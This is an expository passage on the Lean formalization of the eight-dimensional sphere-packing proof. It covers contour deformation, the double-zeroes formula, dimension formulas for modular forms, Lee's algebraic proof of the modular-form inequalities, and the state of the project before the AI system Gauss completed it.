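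The proof about double zeros needs rectangles without a top. Hariharan therefore extended the theorem to show that, under suitable conditions, integrating straight up from x₁ + iy to infinity gives the same result as integrating across to x₂ + iy and then up. He closes the rectangle at a height m and applies mathlib's theorem. The top side always has length x₂ − x₁, and f tends to 0 as m grows, so the integral along that side also tends to 0.

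By June 2025 he had sorry-free versions of this and was trying to prove one with weaker assumptions, which still had a sorry. The sorry-free versions require f to be integrable on the vertical lines. In Lean, this means that the integral of |f| must be finite, which is stronger than requiring the integral to exist as a limit. For example, the integral of sin(t)/t from 0 to m approaches π/2 as m grows, but the integral of |sin(t)/t| grows without bound. The magic function meets the stronger condition, so the project could use the theorem unchanged. Hariharan and colleagues note that contributors to PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a Lean project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao, independently proved equivalent results.

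### Where −4 sin²(π‖x‖²/2) comes from

Write u for ‖x‖² and W(z) for φ₀(−1/z) · z², the weight that appears, shifted or multiplied by −2, in the first five integrals of a. The double-zeroes formula states that, for u > 2,

a(x) = −4 sin²(πu/2) · ∫ W(z) e^(πiuz) dz, with z going from 0 straight up to infinity.

The proof starts from the right-hand side and recovers the six integrals. First, it splits the squared sine into exponentials:

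−4 sin²(πu/2) = e^(−πiu) − 2 + e^(πiu).

Multiplying e^(πiuz) by e^(−πiu) gives e^(πiu(z − 1)). Putting z + 1 in place of z then restores the original exponential and moves the path one unit to the left. The last term moves the path to the right in the same way. The right-hand side is now a sum of three integrals along vertical lines:

- from −1 up to infinity, with weight W(z + 1)
- from 0 up to infinity, with weight −2W(z)
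- from 1 up to infinity, with weight W(z − 1)

On the first line, the part from −1 to −1 + i is I₁. Hariharan's theorem replaces the rest of the line by a path that goes across to i, which is I₂, and then up from i. The third line becomes I₃, I₄ and another path up from i. The middle line needs no moving, because it already consists of I₅ and a path up from i. This accounts for the first five integrals and leaves three integrals along the same path, which combine into

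∫ [W(z + 1) − 2W(z) + W(z − 1)] e^(πiuz) dz, with z going from i up to infinity.

This equals I₆ if the expression in square brackets is 2φ₀(z). The transformation rule for φ₀ in Sphere Packing in R^8's *Fourier Eigenfunctions with Double Zeroes* gives

W(z) = φ₀(z) · z² − (12i/π) · φ₋₂(z) · z − (36/π²) · φ₋₄(z),

where φ₋₂ and φ₋₄ are quotients of the same kind as φ₀. All three keep their values when z increases by 1, so for this purpose W behaves like a quadratic polynomial Az² + Bz + C with constant coefficients. Adding the values of such a polynomial at z + 1 and z − 1 and subtracting twice its value at z always gives 2A, here 2φ₀(z). The numbers 1, −2, 1 that cancel the unwanted terms are also the coefficients of the three exponentials in −4 sin²(πu/2).

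The condition u > 2 comes from φ₋₄. At the point z = it, it grows like e^(2πt), while e^(πiuz) shrinks like e^(−πut), so the integral is finite only when u is greater than 2. From u = 4 onwards, the squared sine supplies the double zeros. As u comes down to 2, the integral grows in proportion to 1/(u − 2). This cancels one of the sine's two zeros there and leaves a single zero at distance √2, as Viazovska's construction requires. (Hariharan and colleagues include √2 in their statement of the formula. The integral is infinite there, but Lean assigns it the value 0, and both sides are 0 anyway.)

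The formula for b has ψ_I(z) in place of W(z). Shifting ψ_I by one unit in either direction gives ψ_T, so the expression in square brackets is 2ψ_T − 2ψ_I. This equals −2ψ_S, the weight in J₆.

Hariharan and colleagues report that Sacchi's group used the theorem about unbounded rectangles to prove the formula for a in pull request 229. A small change of variables had held Sacchi up in Bologna. The project's code describes the path of I₂ as z = −1 + t + i for t from 0 to 1, while the rectangle theorem integrates over the real part of z, from −1 to 0. The proof was still a pull request when The Sphere Packing Project published its history, after Gauss had completed the formalization.

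The formula gives no information about distances up to √2, and the proof needs the value of a at the origin. Viazovska therefore extended it. Along z = it, −W(z) differs from

(36/π²) · e^(2πt) − (8640/π) · t + 18144/π²

by an amount that shrinks like t² · e^(−2πt). Subtracting these three terms leaves an integral that is finite for every u ≥ 0, and the integrals of the terms themselves have simple formulas, such as 36/(π³(u − 2)) for the first. Putting the pieces back together gives an expression that makes sense at every distance and yields a(0) = −8640i/π.

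This expression agrees with a for u > 2. To conclude that they agree everywhere, Hariharan uses the identity principle. The principle is in mathlib and applies to analytic functions, which are functions that equal a power series near each point. He infers that a is analytic because it is smooth, but a smooth function of a real variable need not be analytic. His conclusion is still correct because the six integrals are also defined and holomorphic for complex u near the half-line u ≥ 0, though this has to be proved in Lean.

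### How straight paths turn into arcs

The other property concerns the Fourier transform. To transform I₁ + I₂, one first moves the transform inside the integral over z. Mathlib had what this requires, namely a theorem for exchanging two integrals and the Fourier transform of a bell curve in any dimension. The result is

∫ φ₀(−1/(z + 1)) · (z + 1)² · z⁻⁴ · e^(πi‖y‖²·(−1/z)) dz,

with z going from −1 up to −1 + i and then across to i. Now substitute w = −1/z. The powers of w cancel, and because φ₀ has period 1, the integral becomes

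∫ φ₀(−1/(w − 1)) · (w − 1)² · e^(πi‖y‖²w) dw.

This is exactly the integrand of I₃ and I₄. Only the path is wrong. On the path of I₁, z = −1 + it, so w = (1 + it)/(1 + t²):

| t | z | w = −1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| ½ | −1 + 0.5i | 0.8 + 0.4i |
| 1 | −1 + i | 0.5 + 0.5i |

All three values of w are at distance ½ from the point ½, as is w for every other t between 0 and 1, so the vertical segment becomes a quarter circle from 1 to ½ + ½i. The horizontal segment of I₂ becomes a quarter circle around ½i, from ½ + ½i to i. But the paths of I₃ and I₄ go straight up from 1 to 1 + i and then straight across to i. To show that the transform of I₁ + I₂ is I₃ + I₄, the team had to replace the two arcs with these two segments.

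Hariharan planned to do this in two stages. A new version of Cauchy's theorem would replace each arc, a quarter circle, with two sides of a square, giving a staircase from 1 through 1 + ½i, ½ + ½i and ½ + i to i. Mathlib's rectangle theorem would then move the inner corner of the staircase out to 1 + i. The second stage was routine, so all the difficulty was in the first.

This would imply that the transform also turns I₃ + I₄ back into I₁ + I₂. The path of I₅ becomes the path of I₆ without bending, so exchanging those two integrals needs no new theorem. For b, the transformation rule for ψ_T supplies the extra minus sign.

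### The point where the paths touch the real line

Both the arcs and the straight segments start at 1, which lies on the real line. The functions that make up φ₀ are defined only above that line and cannot be extended across it. In the thread that Massot had started, the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir suggested following a well-known elementary proof of Cauchy's theorem. Buzzard asked whether the integrand was holomorphic on some open set containing the whole path. Hariharan replied that no such set existed, so that theorem did not apply.

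Buzzard then began to doubt that the integrals were finite at all. A pencil-and-paper calculation on a train suggested that the integrand grew enormously near 1, in which case even the definition of a would make no sense. The cause turned out to be a sign. The blueprint, like Viazovska's published paper, gave the bound for φ₀(z) high above the real line as a multiple of e^(−2πiz), whose absolute value grows exponentially with height. The useful bound is e^(2πiz), whose absolute value shrinks. (The printed statement is still true, since a function that shrinks is also bounded by one that grows.)

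With the right sign, the integrand tends rapidly to 0 near 1. At the point 1 + iε, the argument of φ₀ is i/ε, at height 1/ε, so the integrand is at most a constant times ε² · e^(−2π/ε). For ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. On the first arc, the argument of φ₀ is 1 + i/t, so its height also tends to infinity as the arc approaches 1. Therefore, if the integrand is 0 at 1, it is continuous on both paths and on the region between them.

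#### Ideas for replacing the arcs

Hariharan's thesis suggests approximating the arc by staircases with smaller and smaller steps. By the rectangle theorem, every staircase gives the same integral as the two sides of the square, and in the limit this should also be the integral along the arc. He expected the sequence of staircases to be very hard to define in Lean. The limit also needs care, because the staircases get close to the arc without following its direction. For a quarter circle of radius 1, every staircase has length 2, but the arc has length π/2, about 1.57. So it is not enough that the points of the staircases converge to points of the arc. To get around this, one could take the limit for the horizontal and vertical steps separately. He also suggested proving Cauchy's theorem for triangles first and using triangles to approximate the arc.

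In June 2025, Heather Macbeth told the others in Massot's thread that she had been discussing a "trick" for this path with Mehta, Hariharan and Kontorovich. She offered to write it up so that the team could decide between using it, building a full theory of path integrals and doing something in between. Others made more suggestions over the next three weeks:

- Chambert-Loir proposed shrinking the closed path slightly, so that it lies inside the region where the function is holomorphic, and then letting it grow back to its original size.
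- Junyan Xu suggested finding a primitive for the shrunken path, meaning a function F whose derivative is the integrand f. The integral of f along any path is then F(end) − F(start), so the route cannot matter.
- Mario Carneiro suggested cutting off the sharp tip at 1 with a short segment at height ε and letting ε tend to 0.

Any of these could have worked on paper, but six months later the team had no Lean proof. In December, Kontorovich wrote in *Multivariate complex analysis*, a thread Kudryashov (2025) had started, that he was largely convinced practical applications did not need general paths. Buzzard replied that the sphere-packing path might be a counterexample. As far as he knew, nobody had found a way to avoid it, and he thought it was making Macbeth reconsider her similar view.

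This contour integral may be the one among the 30 sorrys that Gauss filled in the autumn. But Hariharan and colleagues state that before the completion, the team had no formal proof that a and b are eigenfunctions.

### Gauss's proof in a wedge

The team had already stated the two missing results in Lean as `perm_I₁_I₂` and `perm_J₁_J₂`. On the day of the announcement, Thomas Browning asked in the discussion thread Hariharan had opened what had happened to the "annoyingly shaped contour". Mehta answered with a link to Gauss's proof of the second result, which implies the eigenfunction property of b.

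Hariharan and colleagues describe Gauss's method as a deformation in a wedge-shaped set, based on the Poincaré lemma. For functions on the complex plane, the lemma means that a holomorphic function on a convex region has a primitive. (A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) Kudryashov (2025) had announced a sorry-free proof of a more general version, for convex sets in any number of dimensions, in *Poincaré lemma* in April 2025. The lemma was in mathlib by December.

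Hariharan and colleagues do not give the dimensions of the wedge, but it is easy to find one that works. Take all points x + iy with

1 − 2y < x < 1 + y.

This is a wedge with its tip at 1, opening upwards. It lies above the real line, so the integrand is holomorphic on it. It contains both arcs and both straight segments except for their common starting point, the tip. Since the wedge is convex, the Poincaré lemma gives the integrand a primitive on it, so any two paths inside it with the same endpoints give the same integral.

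The remaining difficulty is the tip of the wedge, the point 1, where both paths start. They can instead start at a small height ε, with a short segment joining the two starting points. The lemma then applies, because the shortened paths and the segment lie inside the wedge. If w = x + iy is in the wedge, the argument of φ₀ has height y/|w − 1|², which is more than 1/(5y). This height tends to infinity as w approaches the tip, so the integrand tends to 0. As ε shrinks, the integrals along the short segment and the missing pieces of the two paths tend to 0, so the integrals along the full paths are equal. This argument handles both arcs at once and needs no staircase.

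Most of its ingredients had already come up in the team's discussions. Xu had proposed a primitive, and Carneiro had proposed cutting off the tip. On 29 December, Kudryashov had replied to Buzzard's message about the sphere-packing path by pointing to the Poincaré lemma in mathlib as the starting point for a more general theorem. The team seems to have needed a finished Lean proof more than a mathematical idea. It had also been unsure whether to write a proof for this one path or wait for a general theory.

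Gauss's proof covers only contours of these shapes. That is enough for the packing theorem, but a project with a differently shaped contour might have to find another suitable region and repeat much of the work. Hariharan and colleagues would like to generalize the argument to a broader class of contours. In June, Birkbeck had written in Massot's thread that such a result would help "much more widely" than in sphere packing.

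A general theorem would allow any path in any region without holes, convex or not. Kudryashov explained that he needed convexity only because he lacked smooth homotopies, which smoothly deform one path into another. In January 2026 Xu was planning a different approach, which would define the integral of a holomorphic function along any continuous path, however jagged, and lead to a general residue theorem. Loeffler (2026) said in *Formalizing modular forms*, a talk given in April, that the "local" parts of complex analysis formalize well but the "global" geometric theory is much harder.

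## Modular forms and the two inequalities

The weight functions in the integrals for a and b (φ₀, ψ_I, ψ_S and ψ_T) are quotients of modular forms or of nearly modular functions. Birkbeck and Lee had to supply the identities relating these forms, and then prove the two inequalities that give g and its Fourier transform the right signs.

### The forms in the proof

A modular form of weight k is a holomorphic function f on the upper half of the complex plane that satisfies

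f(z + 1) = f(z) and f(−1/z) = zᵏ · f(z)

and stays bounded as z moves up towards infinity. The first equation makes f a function of q = e^(2πiz). Because f is bounded, no negative powers of q occur, so f is a power series a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …. If a₀ = 0, then f tends to 0 high up in the plane, and mathematicians call it a cusp form.

According to Loeffler, this definition had been in mathlib for many years, and Birkbeck had more recently formalized the standard examples, the Eisenstein series. For even k ≥ 4, E_k is the sum of (cz + d)⁻ᵏ over all pairs of integers (c, d) except (0, 0), scaled so that a₀ = 1. Replacing z with −1/z multiplies the sum by zᵏ and otherwise only reorders its terms, which is why E_k is modular.

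For k = 2 the sum does not converge absolutely, so rearranging its terms can change its value. *Modular forms*, a chapter of *Sphere Packing in Lean*, therefore defines E₂ by its power series. The second equation then holds only with a correction:

E₂(−1/z) = z² · E₂(z) − 6iz/π.

This makes E₂ a quasimodular form. The correction term looks like a nuisance, but the constant in the inequalities comes from it.

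The discriminant form is the infinite product Δ = q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · …, a cusp form of weight 12. Since |q| < 1, no factor is zero, so dividing by Δ is safe everywhere above the real line.

The last ingredients are three theta functions:

Θ₂ = Σ e^(πi(n + ½)²z), Θ₃ = Σ e^(πin²z), Θ₄ = Σ (−1)ⁿ e^(πin²z),

each summed over all whole numbers n. The proof uses only their fourth powers H₂, H₃ and H₄, which have weight 2. These satisfy neither of the two equations exactly. Moving z to z + 1 swaps H₃ with H₄ and changes the sign of H₂, and the other substitution swaps H₂ with H₄ up to a sign and the usual power of z. They are modular only for a smaller group of symmetries, called level 2. (Level 1 means the full group.)

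| Form | Weight | Level | First terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₂ (quasimodular) | 2 | 1 | 1 − 24q − 72q² − … |
| E₄ | 4 | 1 | 1 + 240q + 2160q² + … |
| E₆ | 6 | 1 | 1 − 504q − 16632q² − … |
| Δ | 12 | 1 | q − 24q² + 252q³ − … |
| H₂ | 2 | 2 | 16q^(1/2) + 64q^(3/2) + … |
| H₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 + 8q^(1/2) + 24q + … |
| H₄ | 2 | 2 | 1 − 8q^(1/2) + 24q − … |

The weights in the integrals are built from these:

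φ₀ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)² / Δ

ψ_S = −H₂³ · (2H₂² + 5H₂H₄ + 5H₄²) / (2Δ)

The other two come from ψ_S by symmetry, with ψ_I(z) = z² · ψ_S(−1/z) and ψ_T(z) = ψ_I(z + 1). ψ_S decays at half the exponential rate of φ₀ because its series starts with a multiple of q^(1/2), while that of φ₀ starts with a multiple of q (see the first terms in the table).

### Proving an identity from one coefficient

Many steps of the proof are identities between such forms. One of them is

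Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728.

The left side is a product and the right side is a combination of sums, and multiplying out both would mean comparing infinitely many coefficients. The theory of modular forms reduces this to one. Both E₄³ and E₆² have weight 12, and their expansions start like this:

E₄³ = 1 + 720q + …

E₆² = 1 − 1008q + …

The constant terms cancel, so E₄³ − E₆² is a cusp form of weight 12 that starts with 1728q. The space of such forms is one-dimensional, so this one is a constant multiple of Δ. Since Δ starts with q, the constant must be 1728. The proof doesn't need any later coefficients, but those of q² can serve as a check. They are 179280 in E₄³ and 220752 in E₆², and the difference, −41472, is 1728 times −24, the coefficient of q² in Δ.

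Hariharan and colleagues describe the dimension formulas for level 1 as essential for proving identities of this kind, and describe proving the formulas as a notable obstacle.

### Finding the dimension without a contour

Textbooks usually find the dimensions of spaces of modular forms by counting zeros. The two symmetries can move every point above the real line into the region where the real part lies between −½ and ½ and |z| is at least 1. Integrating f′/f around the edge of that region counts the zeros of f inside it. This gives the valence formula: the zeros of a nonzero form of weight k add up to k/12, with a zero at i counting as a half and a zero at the region's lower corners as a third. A nonzero form of negative weight would need a negative number of zeros, so none exists. The dimensions for positive weights follow with a little more work.

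Loeffler calls this proof very difficult to formalize. It requires an explicit description of the contour, which is tedious to write, and a proof of which points are inside it. If f has zeros on the edge, the integral is undefined, so the contour has to go around them. Eberl made this approach work in Isabelle, another proof checker, with what Loeffler lists as a "detour calculus", and *Modular Forms*, an Isabelle entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives the dimensions together with explicit bases. But the team working in Lean was already struggling with one awkward path.

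Birkbeck and Loeffler avoided contours entirely. Their proof has two parts.

They first proved that 0 is the only form of negative weight, using an argument that Kontorovich suggested and they formalized in autumn 2024. It treats a form f of negative weight k as a function of q on the disc |q| < 1 and uses the maximum modulus principle, which states that a holomorphic function is constant if its absolute value reaches a maximum inside its domain. Replacing z by −1/z multiplies |f| by |z|ᵏ. This raises the height of z only if |z| < 1, in which case |z|ᵏ > 1 because k is negative. Using the symmetries to move a point upwards therefore never makes |f| smaller. Since they can bring any point to a height of at least √3/2, |f| reaches its maximum where |q| is at most e^(−π√3), about 0.004, which is well inside the disc. So f is constant, and the only constant that satisfies f(−1/z) = zᵏ · f(z)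 is 0. For weight 0, the same reasoning shows that the forms are exactly the constants, so the space has dimension 1.

The second part uses Δ to move between weights. If f is a cusp form of weight k, then f and Δ both have a factor of q, which cancels in f/Δ, so f/Δ is a modular form of weight k − 12. Multiplying by Δ reverses this, so cusp forms of weight k correspond exactly to modular forms of weight k − 12. Below weight 12 the quotient would have negative weight, so the only cusp form is 0. Subtracting a₀ · E_k from any other form of weight 4 or more gives a cusp form. Hence the spaces of weight 4, 6, 8 and 10 have dimension 1, the space of weight 12 has dimension 2, and each further increase of 12 in the weight adds 1 to the dimension.

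Weight 2 needs a separate argument because E₂ is not modular. If there were a form f of weight 2, scaled to have constant term 1, then f² would equal E₄ and f³ would equal E₆, so E₄³ and E₆² would both equal f⁶. This is impossible because E₄³ − E₆² = 1728Δ, which is not zero.

In the second part, the difficulty was to show that Δ is modular, since the identity Δ(−1/z) = z¹² · Δ(z) is not obvious from the product. The logarithmic derivative of the product is 2πi · E₂, so the transformation rule for Δ follows from the one for E₂.

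This work has reached mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues report that the library has accepted E₂, and by June 2026 it also had the Lean community's *Dimension formula and Sturm bound for level 1 modular forms*. That file contains the correspondence given by Δ, the dimension for every even weight, and a consequence called the Sturm bound. By this bound, a form of weight k is zero if all its coefficients up to q^(k/12) are zero, so two forms of weight 24 are equal if their coefficients agree up to q².

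### Derivatives, and a tactic for limits

Lee's proof of the inequalities also needs derivatives. The project uses D = (1/2πi) · d/dz, which multiplies the coefficient of qⁿ by n. The derivative of a modular form is not quite modular, because differentiating the factor zᵏ in the second equation produces an extra term. The Serre derivative subtracts a multiple of E₂, whose own correction cancels it:

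∂ₖF = DF − (k/12) · E₂ · F.

If F is a modular form of weight k, then ∂ₖF is a modular form of weight k + 2.

This turns identities about derivatives into questions about dimensions. For example, ∂₄E₄ has weight 6, and the forms of weight 6 are the multiples of E₆. The constant term of DE₄ is 0, and that of (4/12) · E₂E₄ is ⅓, so ∂₄E₄ must be −E₆/3. Written out, this is the second of three identities due to Srinivasa Ramanujan:

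DE₂ = (E₂² − E₄)/12

DE₄ = (E₂E₄ − E₆)/3

DE₆ = (E₂E₆ − E₄²)/2

The project's file *Ramanujan Identities for Eisenstein Series* proves these identities this way. Together, they imply that the derivative of any polynomial in E₂, E₄ and E₆ is another polynomial in E₂, E₄ and E₆, which reduces long calculations with derivatives to ordinary algebra.

In Lean, finding a constant term means proving a limit as z goes up to infinity. The limits of the individual forms are easy to state (1 for E₂, E₄, E₆, H₃ and H₄, and 0 for H₂), but a proof about a polynomial in them would have to apply the rules for limits of sums, products and powers one after another. The team therefore wrote a tactic, `tendsto_cont`. As Hariharan and colleagues explain, it takes the limits of the separate functions from the context and has Lean check automatically that the expression combining them is continuous. From H₂ → 0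 and H₄ → 1, for instance, it can conclude that

H₄³ · (2H₄² + 5H₄H₂ + 5H₂²) → 2,

a limit that comes up again in Lee's proof. Like `norm_numI`, the tactic deals with something nobody would write out on paper.

### The theta functions and Gauss's theorem about other levels

The dimension formula applies only to level 1, but the theta functions have level 2, so the team combined them into forms of level 1. The simplest case is the Jacobi identity, H₂ + H₄ = H₃. Let g = H₂ + H₄ − H₃ (unrelated to the magic function). Under both symmetries g only changes sign, apart from the usual power of z, so g² is a modular form of weight 4 and level 1. At infinity g² tends to (0 + 1 − 1)² = 0, so it is a cusp form. The only cusp form of weight 4 is 0, so g = 0. *Jacobi theta identities*, a later file of the project, uses the same approach in weight 12 to prove Δ = (H₂H₃H₄)²/256.

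The formulas for the derivatives of the theta functions, such as ∂₂H₂ = (H₂² + 2H₂H₄)/6, took more ingenuity to prove. *Theta Derivative Identities* defines an error term for each formula, the difference between its two sides. It works out how the symmetries permute these error terms and combines them into two forms of level 1. Both are cusp forms of weight below 12, so they are zero, which implies the error terms are zero too.

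Because of these tricks, the proof of the packing theorem never uses the dimension of any space of modular forms at level 2 or higher. Gauss still proved that these spaces are finite-dimensional for every subgroup of finite index in the full symmetry group, meaning that finitely many shifted copies of the subgroup make up the whole group. Hariharan and colleagues note that the theorem did not strictly require this result, although the blueprint had already listed it for congruence subgroups.

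Loeffler says the usual textbook proofs rely on heavy machinery from the geometry of surfaces. The blueprint follows an alternative that Loeffler found in 2010. Let f be a form of weight k for a group of index d. Transforming f by one symmetry from each of the group's d cosets and multiplying the results gives a form of level 1 and weight kd. If the series for f starts late enough, so does the series for the product. The product is then zero by the Sturm bound, so f is zero too. A form is therefore determined by finitely many of its coefficients.

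At level 2, for example, the index is 6, so a form of weight 2 leads to a product of weight 12. If the coefficients of 1, q^(1/2) and q are all zero, the form is zero. The space therefore has dimension at most 3. (It is actually 2, with H₂ and H₄ as a basis, and Loeffler points out that the method gives only upper bounds in general.)

In April 2026, Loeffler described the formalization of this argument outside Gauss's code as still in progress, with only the negative-weight case finished. Gauss had therefore proved something that number theorists working in Lean wanted, whether or not the sphere-packing proof needed it. The proof would still have to meet mathlib's standards to be useful to them.

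### The two inequalities

For distances r greater than √2, *Proof of Theorem 5.3*, the last chapter of *Sphere Packing in Lean*, writes the magic function as

g(r) = (π/2160) · sin²(πr²/2) · ∫ A(t) · e^(−πr²t) dt,

with t running from 0 to infinity. The squared sine and the exponential are never negative, so g(r) ≤ 0 follows if A(t) is negative for every t. The Fourier transform ĝ has the same formula with another function B in place of A, and it is enough for B(t) to be positive. The two functions are

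A(t) = −t² · [φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²) · ψ_S(i/t)]

B(t) = −t² · [φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²) · ψ_S(i/t)]

The formula for ĝ holds for every r > 0, not only for r > √2, because the factor 36/π² cancels the parts of the two terms in B that grow like multiples of e^(2πt) as t grows. The proof needs this full range because the condition on ĝ, unlike the one on g, also covers distances below √2.

To simplify the inequalities, Lee multiplies by Δ, which is positive on the imaginary axis, and names the numerators:

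F = (E₂E₄ − E₆)²

G = H₂³ · (2H₂² + 5H₂H₄ + 5H₄²)

Then φ₀ = F/Δ and ψ_S = −G/(2Δ), and the conditions on A and B become

F(it) + (18/π²) · G(it) > 0 and F(it) < (18/π²) · G(it) for all t > 0.

The condition on A is easy to prove. By Ramanujan's second identity, E₂E₄ − E₆ equals 3 · DE₄, whose coefficients are all positive, so F is the square of a positive number at every point z = it with t > 0. H₂ and H₄ are also positive at these points, so G is positive too.

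The condition on B is harder because it compares two functions of different weights, and because 18/π² seems to come from nowhere, since F and G have whole-number coefficients. Some values of F/G show how little room there is:

| t | F(it)/G(it) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.982 |
| ½ | 1.817 |
| limit as t → 0 | 18/π² ≈ 1.824 |

At t = ½ the ratio is within half a percent of the limit, and the difference keeps shrinking as t decreases. Checking the inequality at many points, however closely spaced, would therefore not prove it.

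The introduction to Lee's paper, the blueprint and the article by Hariharan and colleagues all print this inequality the wrong way round. The blueprint's proof ends by showing that F/G is less than 18/π², the opposite of the printed inequality. The printed version is false for every t, so nobody could prove it in Lean.

### From numerical bounds to algebra

Viazovska proved both inequalities by replacing the functions with finite approximations and bounding the errors. A computer then did the remaining finite calculation using interval arithmetic. This method represents each number by an interval certain to contain it, so rounding can widen the interval without making the result wrong.

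*On Viazovska's modular form inequalities* (Romik, 2023) gave the first proof without a computer. For the condition on B, it uses the exact values of the forms at z = i, some of which follow from symmetry. Since −1/i = i, the equation for E₆ becomes E₆(i) = −E₆(i), so E₆(i) = 0. The rule for E₂ likewise gives E₂(i) = 3/π. Romik treats t < 1 and t ≥ 1 separately and reduces both cases to comparisons at t = 1.

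A talk by Romik in Berkeley led Lee to look for an even simpler proof. In *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*, Lee (2024) proves that the ratio F(it)/G(it) decreases as t grows and that its limit as t approaches 0 is 18/π², so the ratio is less than 18/π² for every positive t.

**The limit.** Small values of t are hard to handle directly, because q is close to 1 there and the series converge slowly. Lee therefore replaces t by 1/t and lets t go to infinity. The transformation rules give

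F(i/t) = t¹²F − (12t¹¹/π) · (E₂E₄ − E₆) · E₄ + (36t¹⁰/π²) · E₄²

G(i/t) = t¹⁰ · H₄³ · (2H₄² + 5H₄H₂ + 5H₂²)

where the forms on the right are all evaluated at it. Now divide both by t¹⁰. F and E₂E₄ − E₆ shrink exponentially, which outweighs any power of t, and E₄ tends to 1, so the first line tends to 36/π². The second line is the limit from the `tendsto_cont` example, which is 2. The ratio therefore tends to 18/π². The 36/π² is the square of 6/π, the constant in the correction term for E₂, so the odd-looking number measures how far E₂ is from being modular.

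**Getting rid of the constant.** By the quotient rule, the derivative of F(it)/G(it) with respect to t is −2π · L/G², where

L = (DF) · G − F · (DG).

So it is enough to prove that L is positive on the imaginary axis. This inequality no longer involves π, and both terms of L have the same weight. One can also replace D by the Serre derivative ∂₁₀ in both places, because the two extra E₂ terms cancel.

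**Differentiating again.** The functions F and G satisfy two differential equations that are almost the same:

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (5/6) · E₄F + 7200 · Δ · (−DE₂)

∂₁₂∂₁₀G = (5/6) · E₄G − 640 · Δ · H₂

Lee applies ∂₂₂ to L and uses the product rule. The terms with both first derivatives cancel, and so do the terms with 5/6, which leaves

∂₂₂L = Δ · [7200 · (−DE₂) · G + 640 · H₂ · F].

Everything on the right is positive on the imaginary axis. (The minus sign in front of DE₂ is correct, since the coefficients of E₂ after the first are all negative.)

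If the Serre derivative ∂₂₂L is positive, then L is positive provided it is also positive for very large t. Because DΔ = E₂Δ, dividing L by Δ^(22/12) turns the Serre derivative into an ordinary one. The derivative of L/Δ^(22/12) with respect to t is −2π · ∂₂₂L/Δ^(22/12), which is negative, so the quotient decreases as t grows. If the quotient is positive for very large t, it is therefore positive for all smaller t, and so is L.

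Dividing L by FG gives DF/F − DG/G. For large t, the first term of each series dominates. F starts with a multiple of q² and G with a multiple of q^(3/2), so the difference tends to 2 − 3/2 = ½ as t grows. Hence L is positive for large t and therefore for all t, which proves the inequality.

Most of this argument is calculation that a computer can check exactly. Every quasimodular form of level 1 is a polynomial in E₂, E₄ and E₆, so an identity between such forms is an identity between polynomials. Lee checked these identities with the algebra system SageMath and also proved them by hand.

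### How much was formal by January 2026

Hariharan and colleagues explain that Lee's proof was easier to formalize and let the team develop the theory of quasimodular forms in Lean. Following Viazovska would have required error bounds for infinite series and a numerical calculation that Lean could verify, and hardly anyone could have reused these. Lee's proof requires more theory at the start, but other projects can use that theory, including Ramanujan's identities and the Serre derivative. In *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle*, Lee (2026) has already applied the same methods to a different problem about Fourier transforms. Lee also formalized several of the results in Lean, using AI tools to help write the code. By then, in August 2026, mathlib included E₂, the derivative D and the Serre derivative.

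To state the inequalities in Lean, the team needed to restrict functions to the imaginary axis. Hariharan and colleagues define `ResToImagAxis`, which turns a function F on the upper half of the complex plane into a function of a real number t, equal to F(it) when t is positive and 0 otherwise. F accepts only points above the real line, so the definition has to include a proof that i · t is such a point. Lean finds that proof automatically from the assumption that t is positive. The values are still complex numbers, for which "greater than 0" is not the ordinary comparison, so the team had to prove that they are real before proving that they are positive.

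Before Gauss's final run, people had written this definition and its basic properties, and proved the dimension formula, Ramanujan's identities, the Jacobi identity and the derivatives of the theta functions. The two inequalities, `FG_inequality_1` for A and `FG_inequality_2` for B, were not yet in the main version. In an article written after Gauss had finished, Hariharan and colleagues say that pull request 331 "will" prove them by Lee's method.

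By the spring, *Proof of the Optimal Function Inequalities*, a chapter of *Sphere Packing in R^8*, marked the positivity of F and G and both differential equations as complete in the team's own version. `FG_inequality_1` still contained a `sorry`, although on paper it follows immediately from the positivity of F and G. Probably only the conversion from complex-valued to real-valued functions was missing. For `FG_inequality_2`, the team had the differential equations, which contain most of the algebra, but still had to combine them with the limit and the argument for large t.

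## What was unproved when Gauss started, and what it produced

Gauss worked from version 01a8d5b of the project's code, which Poiroux identified in the Zulip thread that Hariharan opened after the announcement. The table gives the state of each main part of the proof. It follows Hariharan and colleagues' account of the project before the run, with details from the team's discussions in January, so a few entries may not match that exact version.

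| Part of the proof | State | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of packings, density and E8; statement of the theorem | complete | nothing |
| Periodic packings are enough | open | a finished proof (Hariharan was trying AI models on it) |
| Poisson summation for any lattice | partly proved | most of the argument in d dimensions |
| Linear programming bound | partly proved | the two results above |
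| Definitions of a, b and g | complete | nothing |
| Fast decay of a and b | partly proved | some integrability proofs; the step from one variable to eight |
| Double-zeroes formulas | partly proved | pull request 229 for a, not yet merged; the version for b |
| Values of a and b at the origin | open | the extension of those formulas to short distances |
| Fourier transform of a and b | open | a way to replace the arcs by straight paths |
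| Modular forms of level 1 and their derivatives | proved | nothing |
| The two inequalities | partly proved | pull request 331, not yet merged |
| Main theorem | open | everything unfinished above |

The chapter on a and b in *Sphere Packing in R^8*, the later version of the blueprint, still marks the Lean theorem for a(0) as containing a sorry. (The text gives the value as −i/8640, while the Lean statement has the correct −8640i/π.) The same chapter marks the Fourier property of a as complete, although Hariharan and colleagues write that they had no formal proof of it before Gauss. The team may have finished it since, or the mark may mean only that the theorem's own proof contains no sorry, which can be true while a result it relies on, such as `perm_I₁_I₂`, is still unproved.

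The unfinished parts also differed in difficulty. Fast decay and the inequalities mostly required combining existing pieces, while the Fourier property still needed a method that worked in Lean.

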